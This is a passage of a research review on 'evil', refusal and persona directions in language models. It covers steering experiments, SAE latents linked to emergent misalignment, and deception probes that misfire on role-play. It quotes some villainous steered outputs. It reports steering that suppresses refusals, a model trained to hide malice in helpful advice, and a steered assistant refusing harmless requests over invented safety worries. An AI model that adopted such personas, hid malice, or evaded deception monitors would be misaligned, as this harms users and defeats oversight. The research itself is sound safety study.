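The content and refusal terms are worth separating because models seem to handle harmfulness and refusal through different mechanisms. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer, clustered by whether the model would refuse.

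The researchers then computed one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing a harmless request along either direction made the model refuse, so they could not tell the two apart by refusals alone. They then appended a question about whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". Pushing harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

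In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter pointed out that the experiment counts "No" as a refusal, although a model that says "No" has still answered. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting the words models use when they refuse. The objection weakens half of the result, because if the refusal direction promotes the word "No", the model would give that answer whether or not its assessment of the request had changed. The switch to "Certainly" is better evidence, because a general push towards refusal words would not produce it.

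Recognising a harmful request is also different from producing a harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted some of the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, by setting them to zero. They chose the weights that they estimated contributed most to harmful answers, excluding those that mattered for ordinary tasks. Deleting at most about 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even in models that could no longer refuse. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

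Weights found with one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. When Orgad and colleagues targeted refusal instead, they impaired it without impairing the production of harmful content. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to different parts can impair either of two abilities while sparing the other. It is good evidence that refusal and the production of harmful content depend on partly different weights.

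The separation is incomplete, though. The models with deleted weights also refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice, so some of those weights normally suppress refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are tightly coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. Researchers usually take evil directions from around the middle. Perin and colleagues, for example, steered this same model at layer 16 of 32. At that depth, a contrast that changed only harmfulness might still shift activations along the refusal direction.

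Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the weights that produce harmful answers are responsible for emergent misalignment. Deleting those weights before fine-tuning on narrow bad advice did not reduce the broad misbehaviour that followed, but deleting a different small set of weights did, and the models still learned the narrow bad behaviour. Becoming broadly malicious therefore seems to involve more than becoming willing to comply with harmful requests. If evil directions play a part in emergent misalignment, as the persona accounts suggest, a loss of refusal alone is unlikely to explain those directions.

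### What successful steering leaves open

The proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath shows why steering with a direction and examining the answers can fail to reveal the direction's composition. A small push v affects the next-token scores only through Jv, so any part of v that the matrix J sends to zero does not affect the answers. If activations have d dimensions and J has rank r, these parts form a space of d − r dimensions.

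For a mixed direction, the effect on the output is

Jv = JΔtone + JΔcontent + JΔrefusal + JΔvalue

A judge reading the answers sees only the combined effect of the components. Suppose the value component does not change the wording of advice about a lost wallet, so that JΔvalue is zero for that prompt. Otherwise identical vectors with value components of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 would then produce exactly the same advice, and no judge could use it to tell them apart.

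The two steering vectors might have different effects on another prompt, because J depends on the text the model is processing. A component with no effect on advice about wallets could change a choice between two payoffs. The proof establishes equivalence only for a single J, which is a much weaker result than equivalence on every prompt. Varied tests can therefore narrow down what a direction contains, and a crossed design does this by fixing the harmful choice while varying the tone.

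The proof also holds only for small pushes, because it leaves out an error that grows with the square of the steering strength. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered OLMo-3 towards evil with a push half as long as a typical activation, which is probably too large for the approximation to be reliable.

It is hard to say how much freedom remains in practice. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B vary appreciably in only about 60 of their 4,096 dimensions, and they treated the rest as inert. But they used 200 prompts, so if each supplied a single activation, the sample could span at most 200 dimensions. Steering along a direction in which activations vary little may also affect the output. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the inert dimensions are the ones J sends to zero.

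The proof shows that some changes to a steering direction don't affect the model's output, but the paper's own measurements suggest that most random changes do. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering for formality moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the figures were 113.1 and 118.2. A typical perpendicular vector thus changed the output about as much as the steering vector itself.

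### Cleaner contrasts and their limits

The most direct remedy is to pair the evil answers with negative examples that have the same tone. For example, both could use a villain's voice, with one recommending theft and the other recommending that the wallet be returned. The tone shift then cancels out in the subtraction. The table shows how much this and further matching would help in the numerical example.

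| Properties matched on both sides | Length of the direction | Cosine with valuing harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.94 | 0.13 |
| Tone | 2.55 | 0.20 |
| Tone and refusal | 2.06 | 0.24 |
| Tone and harmful content | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| Tone, harmful content and refusal | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Matching the contrast prompts on tone alone helps surprisingly little, because content and refusal still contribute more to the direction than value does. Matching them on tone, content and refusal leaves a direction that reflects only value, but it is very short. If the answers are equally scattered, measuring a shift of 0.5 with the same relative precision as a shift of 3.94 takes about 62 times as many answers.

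Fully matched pairs are also hard to write. Two answers could both say to burn the wallet, one to destroy fingerprints and the other to make the neighbour suffer. The act and the tone are the same, but the second answer has to state a wish for suffering, which is itself harmful content. Nadaf avoids this problem in the answer by processing one fixed text under two descriptions of the speaker, although the descriptions still differ.

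Moskvoretskii and colleagues partly controlled for style in their dialogue format by editing the example conversations so that the evil and harmless versions were similarly informal. In one pair, a friend has been told a secret, and Alex advises either using it to frighten the person who shared it or keeping it secret. The resulting vector raised evil scores by 9.9 points on average, compared with 12.8 for the vector from character descriptions, so a difference in formality can't account for the whole effect. But only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filter, compared with 72% of the descriptions, so the dialogue vector depended more on the judge's selection.

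The motives in the steered text also changed, but not in the same way across models. Sadism became very rare when the researchers steered OLMo-3 with the dialogue vector, but more pronounced when they steered another open model, Apertus-8B, with its own dialogue vector. Matching the style evidently does not determine how much pleasure in harm the direction encodes.

Another remedy is to subtract the average over related traits. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the mean over all the emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common,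 such as their narrative form.

For evil, the related traits might include impoliteness and sarcasm. Suppose the impoliteness direction contains only the same tone shift of 3. Subtracting the average of the evil and impoliteness directions from the evil one leaves shifts of 0, 1, 0.75 and 0.25. The cosine with value is then 0.20, the same as when the tone is matched. The choice of traits is critical because, if the list were cruelty, sadism and vindictiveness, the subtraction would also cancel much of the value component.

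Work on mathematical concepts shows that this kind of subtraction can help without isolating the concept. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), strong steering with vectors built against a single collection of generic mathematics made models write in the style of a derivation. Vectors with the mean removed moved the intended concept in the right direction in 48 of 53 cases in a 32-billion-parameter model, but in only 36 in a 7-billion-parameter one. When the researchers steered texts about a narrow concept with the vector for a broader one, many other concepts moved further than the intended one, whose median rank was between 17th and 48th out of 136. Strongly steering in the opposite direction should have lowered the reading for the intended concept, but it raised the readings for all the concepts.

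Sofroniew and colleagues added a further step, because their emotion vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main directions in which these varied, enough to account for half of the variance. They then removed those directions from each emotion vector:

v′ = v − Σ (v · uᵢ) uᵢ

Here the uᵢ are the directions from neutral text, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The step reduced some token-to-token fluctuation, but the main findings were the same without it. Sofroniew and colleagues think some confounds from their stories probably remain.

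Removing the main directions found in neutral text would probably leave villainous tone, the most important confound, in an evil direction, because neutral text contains little of that tone. To remove the tone, researchers would need to find and remove the directions in text that is theatrical but harmless, such as a pantomime villain giving sound advice.

If tone and value overlap, removing a tone direction also removes the part of the value component that lies along it. In the earlier case, where the two directions had a cosine of 0.5, the removal lowers the cosine between the evil direction and value from 0.49 to 0.15. Most of the lost overlap came from the tone shift, so 0.15 is a better guide to how much the evil answers differed in value. But the removal also shortens the value component from 0.5 to about 0.43.

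## Whether villainous or gloomy wording alone moves the direction

If an evil direction mostly encodes tone, harmless text in that tone should have a high projection on it. In an online post, one experimenter reported finding such text while trying to get Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model from Alibaba, to explain its own evil direction.

The experimenter derived the direction using the code, prompts and judge of Chen, Arditi and colleagues, and it passed the usual checks. Steering along it produced answers with an average evil score of 92.89 out of 100. Evil answers, whether produced by steering or by evil instructions, also had much higher projections than normal ones. To measure projections, the experimenter gave the finished answers to the unsteered model and averaged its activations at layer 20 over each answer. Measurements taken during steering would have meant little,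 because steering adds the direction to the activations whatever the model writes.

### Teaching a model a word for the direction

When the experimenter asked the steered model to describe its state, the replies were evil but rather incoherent. The next attempt used neologism learning, which gives a model a new word and trains its meaning.

A language model begins by looking up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, to get the vector that enters its first layer. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes how to extend this table:

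E′ = [E, e₁, …, eₖ]

E has one column for each existing token, and each e is the column for a new word. Training changes only the new columns. In Qwen2.5-7B, that means 3,584 numbers per new word, compared with roughly seven billion in the rest of the model. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, the model's output is therefore unchanged when a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

Each training example has an instruction, a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that does not. Training adjusts the new word so that including it in the instruction makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The idea comes from the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, which holds that the contexts a word occurs in define its meaning. After training, one can ask the model what the word means.

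The experimenter trained one word on answers the model had written under evil instructions, and another on answers it had written while steered. The first word produced ordinary evil, as expected, but the second did not. The experimenter asked about the second word in many phrasings and had a language model condense the replies into a single instruction, which amounted to "masochistic existential dread", with evil secondary.

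Answers written with this word still scored 80.21 for evil, and their projections were more than two standard deviations higher than those of the steered answers used to train the word. This overshoot recurred across random seeds, traits and steering strengths. A new steering vector computed from the same steered answers had much the same effect as the original one and made the text less coherent, so those answers alone don't explain the overshoot.

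### Dreadful but not evil

A model's definition of a word it has just learned is weak evidence. The experimenter had to write the opening words of each reply, because the model otherwise often treated the new word as a typo. But the experimenter used the definition to design a test that doesn't depend on its accuracy. The experimenter instructed the unsteered model to be dreadful but not evil, and measured its answers in the same way as before.

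These answers had projections comparable to those of the steered answers, but their average evil score was only 18.71. One reply to a question about how to become powerful calls the pursuit of power "a grim mirage, an ephemeral phantom that dances before the desperate". The wording is gloomy and overwrought, but the reply recommends nothing harmful and, if anything, discourages the ambition.

The evil remaining in the dreadful answers can't explain their projections. Their evil score of 18.71 is about a fifth of the steered answers' 92.89. If a fifth of the dreadful answers had been as evil as the steered ones and the rest had been normal, evil alone would have raised the average projection by about a fifth as much as steering did. The actual rise was about as large as the rise from steering, so most of it must have come from something the judge doesn't score as evil.

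The comparison has a flaw that the experimenter acknowledges. The original evil answers came from five fairly unspecific instructions, while the dreadful ones came from a single detailed instruction. The post expresses the gap between two groups of answers as an effect size:

d = (difference between the two averages) / (standard deviation)

A detailed instruction may push the average further. A single instruction may also make the answers more alike, which reduces the standard deviation and raises d. If two averages differ by 4, d is 2 when the standard deviation is 2, and 4 when it is 1. The experimenter therefore claims only that the dreadful answers lie in the same general region as the steered ones, and draws no conclusion from which group is slightly ahead.

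A reverse test, which makes a fairer comparison, gave the model one detailed instruction to be evil but not dreadful. The answers stood out from normal ones slightly less than the dreadful answers had. The experimenter calls this mild evidence that the direction represents dread more than evil, and suggests describing it instead as a dread direction that leads to evil when the model expresses it freely.

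"Mild" is apt because both kinds of answer had high projections. If the direction represented only dread, evil answers without dread should have had low projections. The results better fit a mixture of evil and dread, in which either is enough for a high projection. The reverse test also doesn't show that the direction responds to harmful conduct itself. A model told to avoid dread can still gloat, threaten or sneer, so these answers may have sounded villainous without being gloomy.

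The same procedure gave similar but weaker results for the other two traits in the original method. The model described its word for the sycophancy direction as something like warmth. Answers that were warm but not sycophantic kept a high projection, while their sycophancy score fell from 89.13 to 55.37. The model described its word for the hallucination direction as closer to mysticism, and the trait score did not fall much. This may reflect a judging error, since the judge penalised answers that corrected a false claim and then played along with it for fun. In all three cases, the model described a mood or manner rather than an act.

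### Objections to the dread result

One commenter thought the post showed more about how messy the tools are than about the model's idea of evil. The commenter's main lessons were that steering vectors contain a lot of unintended meaning and that it is hard to train a new word that a model will describe faithfully. The commenter also called the projections convincing in one dimension and asked how strange the data looked in all the others.

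The experiment shows that projection onto this direction does not separate dreadful answers from evil ones, which is a problem for the measure whether or not the model represents them differently. The experiment cannot show whether it does, because a projection ignores every difference at right angles to the direction. Dreadful and evil answers could have the same projection and still be easy to tell apart in the model's full activations.

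Other commenters found the result unsurprising. One argued that the sycophancy direction had always been close to warmth and that researchers had given it too sinister a name. When asked for synonyms of the sycophancy word, the model had offered "crush" and "smitten", which suggest infatuation more than scheming flattery.

The dread may also have come from the steering itself. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered the same model towards evil at the same layer and found that its text quickly lost coherence as the steering got stronger, while its scores on standard knowledge tests barely changed. Strong steering might therefore add a rambling bleakness that has little to do with evil, and a word trained on steered answers would then reflect it. This would explain why only the word from the steered answers came out as dread, but not why the "dreadful but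 not evil" answers had high projections, since the model wrote those without steering.

### Shared machinery for evil, humour and helplessness

Izawa and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that produce these directions, concentrating on attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. Each layer has a few dozen heads, and their outputs add up. The researchers scored each head by the dot product of its contribution to a trait's direction with the total contribution of all the heads in the layer, so a head scores highly if it adds a lot in the same direction as that total.

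Izawa and colleagues scored attention heads for six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a "loser" persona marked by chronic helplessness. In layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, the same three heads, which they call "style modulation heads", scored highest for all six. Steering only these heads raised the trait scores. Setting the high-scoring heads in this and two other layers to zero sharply lowered trait scores, with little effect on coherence or general knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B also had three such heads, in layer 14.

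If the evil, joking and helpless personas all depend on the same three heads, an evil direction may partly change something they have in common, such as a departure from a neutral manner. The overlap with the helpless persona is especially suggestive given the dread result. But one head can write many different vectors, so the personas could share heads without sharing a change in manner. The name "style" is the researchers' interpretation, and their judge scored whole answers for each trait without scoring villainous manner separately from villainous advice.

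Izawa and colleagues themselves doubt that the effect is only stylistic. Steering only the three heads usually did the least damage to the model's other abilities, but when they steered towards harmful traits, this method sometimes damaged knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the whole activation did. They conclude that harmful responses "are not just stylistic artifacts". The inference is indirect, because a side effect on a knowledge test doesn't show what else the heads were doing.

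When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions from successive snapshots of OLMo-3's training, they obtained a working evil direction within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Its effect levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of training. They attribute this to evil being "shallow and ubiquitous online". A model that early in training has probably learned menacing vocabulary but is less likely to have a subtle representation of how much someone else's suffering matters, so the early direction may reflect wording.

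However, the early direction's cosine similarity with the final one was only about 0.3, and the share of sadism in the model's evil text grew during training. A direction that at first encodes mostly vocabulary could come to encode more content later.

### Sarcasm and comic evil in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues started with harmful behaviour and looked for the directions that produced it. They used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million latents, then kept the 1,000 whose activity rose most in models that bad training data had made broadly malicious. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that raised its misalignment score most while leaving no more than 10% of its answers incoherent.

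| Latent | Text that activates it |
|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends unethical or reckless schemes |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter |
| "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction about well-known franchises |
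| Miscellaneous fiction | Narrative in mixed genres |
| Understatement | Stories that play down what happens in them |
| Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue in the first person |

Of the ten latents that most strongly affect misalignment, six relate to sarcasm or something near it, and another three to fiction or narrative. Judging by their labels, most of these latents represent ways of writing. But Wang and colleagues chose the labels, with help from a language model, by looking at the texts that activate each latent most. The labels therefore describe where a latent is active and may omit some of the effects of increasing its activation.

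The toxic persona latent brings out a comically evil character. When asked which historical event it would change, the character proposed expanding the colonisation of North America, with more enslavement and killing, because the furs would make it a fortune. When offered a single wish, it chose unlimited control over everybody's lives. The answers are crude and theatrical, but the character's motives are mostly wealth and power, so even these answers are better evidence of callousness than of spite.

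This latent also activates on text that isn't theatrical. In one of the strongest examples, two German airmen of the Second World War laugh about their attacks, and one fondly recalls firing on mansions on a mountainside. They sound cheerful and matter-of-fact. The activation is easier to explain if the latent encodes a kind of person than if it encodes only a stage villain's voice.

Steering with different latents also had different effects on the content of answers. The toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors. The latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors, and the one for sarcasm in fiction was the most effective at producing satirical or absurd answers. A change of voice alone would not explain this difference, so the toxic latent evidently affects what the model recommends as well as how it sounds.

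It is less clear why sarcasm would make a model misaligned. The judge may have taken jokes literally. "Rob a bank, what could go wrong?" contains a harmful recommendation, but the tone signals that it isn't serious. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent such misreadings by having their judge class satirical and absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, which works only when the judge recognizes the joke. Alternatively, a sarcastic persona may lead the model to actually give bad advice, because sarcastic advice is bad advice given as a joke, and the model may sometimes leave out the signs that it is joking.

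Misalignment does not require an exaggerated manner, though. The researchers fine-tuned some models on obviously wrong advice and others on subtly wrong advice. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate two latents, one for sarcasm and satire and one for sarcasm in fiction, and gave more absurd answers. Those trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the latent for understatement. They made fewer illegal recommendations but were slightly more misaligned overall.

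A smaller replication suggests that models can represent cruelty separately from manner. In a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B, it found one latent that responded to fictional villains such as Sauron, one to sarcasm, and one to descriptions of cruelty and torture. Steering with the cruelty latent made the model write that it enjoyed making people suffer. The evil direction that responded to dread came from the same model, so the mixing of tone and cruelty may come from how researchers compute the direction.

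### Deception probes and rehearsed lines

Research on lie detection has a similar problem. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes were classifiers that another group had trained to detect deception from a model's activations. One had learned from instructions to complete factual statements honestly or deceptively, and the other from role-play in which a character had a reason to lie.

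Gupta and colleagues wrote situations in which the model says something untrue without trying to fool anyone. In one, it completes facts sarcastically, calling the Mona Lisa "completely-underappreciated". In another, it plays a game that allows only wrong answers. In a third, it plays an actor rehearsing the role of a student who excuses late work by saying, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The probes wrongly flagged between 87% and 100% of the answers in these tests as deceptive. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model was paraphrasing or translating someone else's deceptive line.

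Reciting a lie and translating one both put a lie in the text, but only the actor speaks as the liar rather than reporting the liar's words. The probes may therefore respond partly to the character the model is playing. The paraphrase results could also have a more mundane explanation, because in the printed example the model surrounds the line with helpful remarks about its own rewording. The researchers averaged the probe's readings over the whole answer, so those remarks would lower the result.

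In tests with odd personas, answers in the voice of a medieval peasant triggered the role-play probe 96% of the time and the other probe 4%. Answers in the voice of a visiting alien rarely triggered either. But the alien in the printed example correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the low rate may only mean that the alien's answers were true.

These tests don't isolate tone, because the sarcastic answers are also false, unlike the sincere ones. A probe that detected falsehood would flag them regardless of tone. Separating tone from falsehood would require sarcastic remarks that are literally true. The tests do show that the probes fail to detect an intention to deceive, which is what people would most like them to detect.

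Only some of this applies to evil directions. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to the probes they tested and warn that other methods, training data and models might behave differently. A false positive rate also depends on the threshold, and an evil direction has no built-in threshold, so the percentages don't measure how often it would mislead. The cause of the false positives is more likely to apply to evil directions too, because the role-play probe and the usual evil direction both come from answers in which a model plays a role on request. Gupta and colleagues also list villainous personas and negative sentiment among the surface features that could trigger a deception probe.

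The design of the tests is the easiest part to reuse. Test scenes could include an actor rehearsing a villain's threat, a translator putting that threat into Spanish, and two friends playing a game of "worst advice only". Nobody in these scenes wants anyone to suffer, so a direction that encoded valuing harm should give low readings for all of them. The dread experiment goes further in one respect, because its answers were mostly harmless in content as well as intent.

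### Out of character, and therefore theatrical

Another possible explanation for the dread result is that the direction responds to anything that sounds unlike a helpful assistant, and that gloom has no special connection with evil. The benevolent side of the contrast is close to how a chat model writes anyway, so the evil answers are both evil and out of character for a helpful assistant.

*The Assistant Axis* shows how much being out of character can do to a model's style. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, and computed

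axis = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average activation over the roles)

They then gave the models roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked simple questions like "What is your name?" while steering away from the assistant end. Moderate steering made the models more likely to stop identifying as AI systems and fully adopt the role. With strong steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. Qwen more often made up a human life for itself, although one of its answers as a debugger included a prayer to "the god of the code".

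These instructions contained no request for villainous, gloomy or theatrical language. The style may come partly from the list of roles, which included bards, ghosts and prophets, because steering away from the assistant also meant steering towards the average of those roles. Even so, the result is consistent with the dread experiment, since a passage about grim mirages and ephemeral phantoms would fit in among the strongly steered answers. If an evil direction points partly away from the assistant, such a passage would have a high projection because it is so unlike an assistant's prose, and an ecstatic prophet's blessing might have an equally high one. The dread experiment did not include cheerful prose of that kind, so it can't separate the effect of gloom from that of strangeness.

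Training on strange but harmless material can also change a model's behavior. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 non-toxic exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in areas such as art, music and architecture. On general questions, 54 of the model's 918 coherent answers (5.9%) then counted as misaligned. Under another scoring rule, switching the judge model raised the rate for the same answers from 3.7% to 8.0%, so the exact figure is unreliable. The researchers did not measure an evil direction, and they say the result could reflect a general weakening of safety training as easily as a change of persona.

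Distance from the assistant is a poor measure of harmfulness. The researchers had models answer an innocuous question as each of the 275 roles, then gave them a harmful request. Models complied more often when their first answer was further from the assistant end of the axis, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, which leaves at least 73% of the variation unexplained. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Both presumably speak in an elevated style, so comparing their projections on an evil direction would show how much of the projection comes from that style and how much from the differences between the two characters.

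## Whether the directions change what a model prefers and chooses

Several groups have tested steered models on choices that leave little room for tone, such as picking between two plainly worded tasks, answering with a single digit or dividing a sum of money. They all used related directions instead of the standard evil direction, built from task choices, dark personality traits, altruism, forgiveness or hostility. Their results therefore apply to the evil direction only as far as these directions resemble it.

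### A direction for what the current persona favours

Gilg and colleagues fitted their preference direction to choices among 6,000 tasks, including real requests to chatbots, competition maths problems and requests for harmful help. They showed these two at a time to Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, which had to carry out one of the two. From the results they estimated a utility μ for each task, such that the task with the higher utility usually wins. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicts the utility from the activation x at the token that ends the user's message:

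μ̂ = w · x + b

Here b is a constant and the vector w is the preference direction. Predicted and actual utilities correlated at 0.87 for tasks left out of the fitting, and at 0.83 for topics left out entirely.

Gemma used its ordinary helpful assistant persona throughout the fitting, so this is not an evil direction. The assistant's least preferred tasks include helping with bribery and false medical claims, so a harmful task normally gets a low score.

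The main test used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The researchers followed each request with a prewritten answer that did what it asked, and applied the probe at the end of the answer. With no persona instructions, the harmful exchanges scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones on average. When the researchers told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, who takes pleasure in suffering and regards cruelty as an end in itself, the harmful exchanges scored 1.15 higher than the harmless ones. The requests and answers were the same, so a probe that responded only to their content would still have scored the harmful exchanges lower.

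The probe might still have picked up the description of Kross at the top of the conversation rather than a change in how the model evaluated anything. To check, the researchers fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a model that condenses a passage into one vector and doesn't choose tasks or play characters. This baseline probe also scored harmful exchanges lower under the assistant, by 3.23. Under Kross the gap narrowed to 1.01 but did not reverse. An instruction to lie did flip the encoder probe's scores for true and false statements, so its scores can reverse in other cases.

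The baseline supports the evaluative reading, but the text of the conversation may account for about two fifths of the shift in the preference probe. Adding Kross moved that probe by 5.67 and the encoder probe by 2.22.

In another test, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, so that the person was either fascinated by a subject or bored by it. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the matching task gained more than any of the other 49 tasks in the set. The interests were harmless, such as talks about AI, and the result suggests that the probe follows preferences in general.

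The flip for harmful tasks is less robust, occurring only in Gemma and only at the end of the inserted answer. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the evil persona only narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless tasks. If the gap reflects preference, a gap near zero would mean the model is indifferent between the two kinds of task, which is closer to callousness than to a liking for harm.

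The probe's predictions for Kross were also weak. When applied to activations recorded under the Kross instructions, the assistant's probe predicted his utilities with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. This was still better than using the assistant's own utilities as the prediction, since those correlated with his at −0.15.

### Preference or obedience to the persona

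To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. At a strength of 6% of a typical activation's length, Gemma picked the task with the added direction about 99% of the time, and picked that same task about 1% of the time when the signs were swapped. A random direction of the same length had no effect. The researchers chose this strength after seeing the results, so the figures slightly overstate the effect, but that choice alone can't explain such a large swing. A change of tone can't explain it either, because the experiment measured which task the model did.

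The Kross persona likes harmful tasks, and the instructions also call for them, so the direction might represent only compliance. But when the researchers added the direction to the harmless task, Kross chose that task.

Moving the persona instructions to an earlier message hardly changed the swing. Gemma's rate of picking the favoured task ranged from 10% to 90%, compared with 6% to 94% before. A test in Llama-3.1-8B applied the ordinary model's probe to versions whose characters came from fine-tuning, so they had no persona instructions to obey. One of these versions had learned to hide malice in helpful-looking advice. Its utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's, but the probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.25.

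These results rule out the simplest compliance account, but Gilg and colleagues concede that the results don't rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or on how much a task stands out. For example, a vector that marked one task as "the one to do" would produce the same choices without representing anything as good. Steering on open-ended requests counts against this explanation, because it produced disdain that a task marker would not explain. Steering one way made the ordinary assistant refuse harmless requests because of invented safety worries, and steering the other way made it turn down work as beneath it.

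The open-ended answers also confirm that the direction doesn't encode evil itself. A judge's evilness rating for the ordinary assistant stayed at the bottom of the scale, 1.02, at every steering strength. When the model played the villain Kross, steering raised the rating from 3.14 to 4.9. Asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused the role and recommended empathy. With steering, it answered as Kross, who chuckled and called the screams "the best part". Pushing the model towards whatever the persona favours thus brought out the villain's voice along with his tastes, as the whole-character account predicts.

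Part of this effect comes from steering weakening the model's refusals. The researchers interpret the change in Kross as steering suppressing a safety-trained refusal, which allowed the persona to show. Steering also made the ordinary assistant comply with up to 65% of harmful requests, compared with none before, although it never sounded evil. At a lower steering strength, the assistant complied with 45% and Kross with 95%, so the persona also increased compliance.

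Three negative results limit what we can conclude from the experiment. In the first, a Qwen-3.5-122B model fine-tuned to be sadistic picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs. The assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting this model's utilities, while a probe fitted to the sadistic model itself scored 0.71. The sadistic model's preferences could therefore be read with a probe, but they did not lie along the assistant's direction.

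Steering also failed on the ordinary Qwen model, where the swing was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Removing the preference direction from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, and removing a random direction changed more of them. Steering along the direction can change Gemma's choices, but Gemma can evidently make the same choices without it.

### Dark-trait latents and one-digit answers

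Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered Llama-3.3-70B with latents that are closer to an evil direction. These latents are associated with the "Dark Triad" of personality traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a disposition to scheme and manipulate). To find them, Berg and Lulla had the model comment on each of 140 statements from personality questionnaires, once as a manipulative exploiter and once as a kind and honest person. They kept the three latents that best distinguished the exploiter's comments. These latents are labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

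A first attempt, with comments shortened to "I strongly agree" or "I strongly disagree", produced no useful contrast. Longer comments convey tone as well as opinions, so the selection may have favoured latents that encode tone. The tests left almost no room for tone, because the steered model had to answer each item with one digit.

For comparison, the researchers steered with the same latents in reverse. They also tried three latents found by searching the labels for keywords such as "narcissistic" and "threats". In a final condition, they told the model to be deeply Machiavellian without steering its activations. The first four measures in the table run from 1 to 5, with higher scores being darker. The last two give the share of moral dilemmas in which the model endorsed the harmful act.

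| Measure | No steering | Contrastive latents | Reversed | Keyword latents | Machiavellian instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 2.10 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Enjoyment of others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 1.93 | 4.42 |
| Self-rated dark traits | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.51 | 2.96 | 4.66 |
| Behavioural vignettes | 1.38 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.83 |
| Harm for little benefit | 20% | 48% | 40% | 46% | 40% |
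| Harm for a large benefit | 20% | 50% | 36% | 56% | 50% |

The callousness score rose from well below the midpoint of 3 to well above it. The score for enjoying others' suffering nearly doubled but stayed below the midpoint, so on average the steered model's answers still leaned towards denying this enjoyment. Its score for reading other people's emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. Berg and Lulla compare this profile to that of people with dark traits, who understand feelings that they don't share.

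The vignettes test what the model would do in everyday situations. Steering raised the scores most for reporting a colleague's error to get ahead and for claiming credit for a team's work, both from 2 to 4. The chooser gains something in both cases, so a callous agent would do the same. The score for retaliating against a public insult rose from 2 to 3.4, which might indicate vengefulness. The dilemma results also suggest selfishness. Steering made the model accept exploiting a child for the family's benefit and hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, harms that benefit the person choosing. It did not change answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

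Steering with the keyword latents raised self-rated dark traits but did not change responses to the vignettes. Berg and Lulla infer that latents chosen for their effects can change behaviour, while latents chosen by label change only self-description. If they are right, a model can represent talk about cruelty separately from whatever makes it choose cruelly.

The evidence for this is limited. The keyword latents raised the endorsement of harm in the dilemmas about as much as the contrastive ones did. The vignettes don't measure behaviour, because the model only rates what it would do, under instructions that describe the exercise as a personality questionnaire. Three latents per method is also a small sample for judging the methods.

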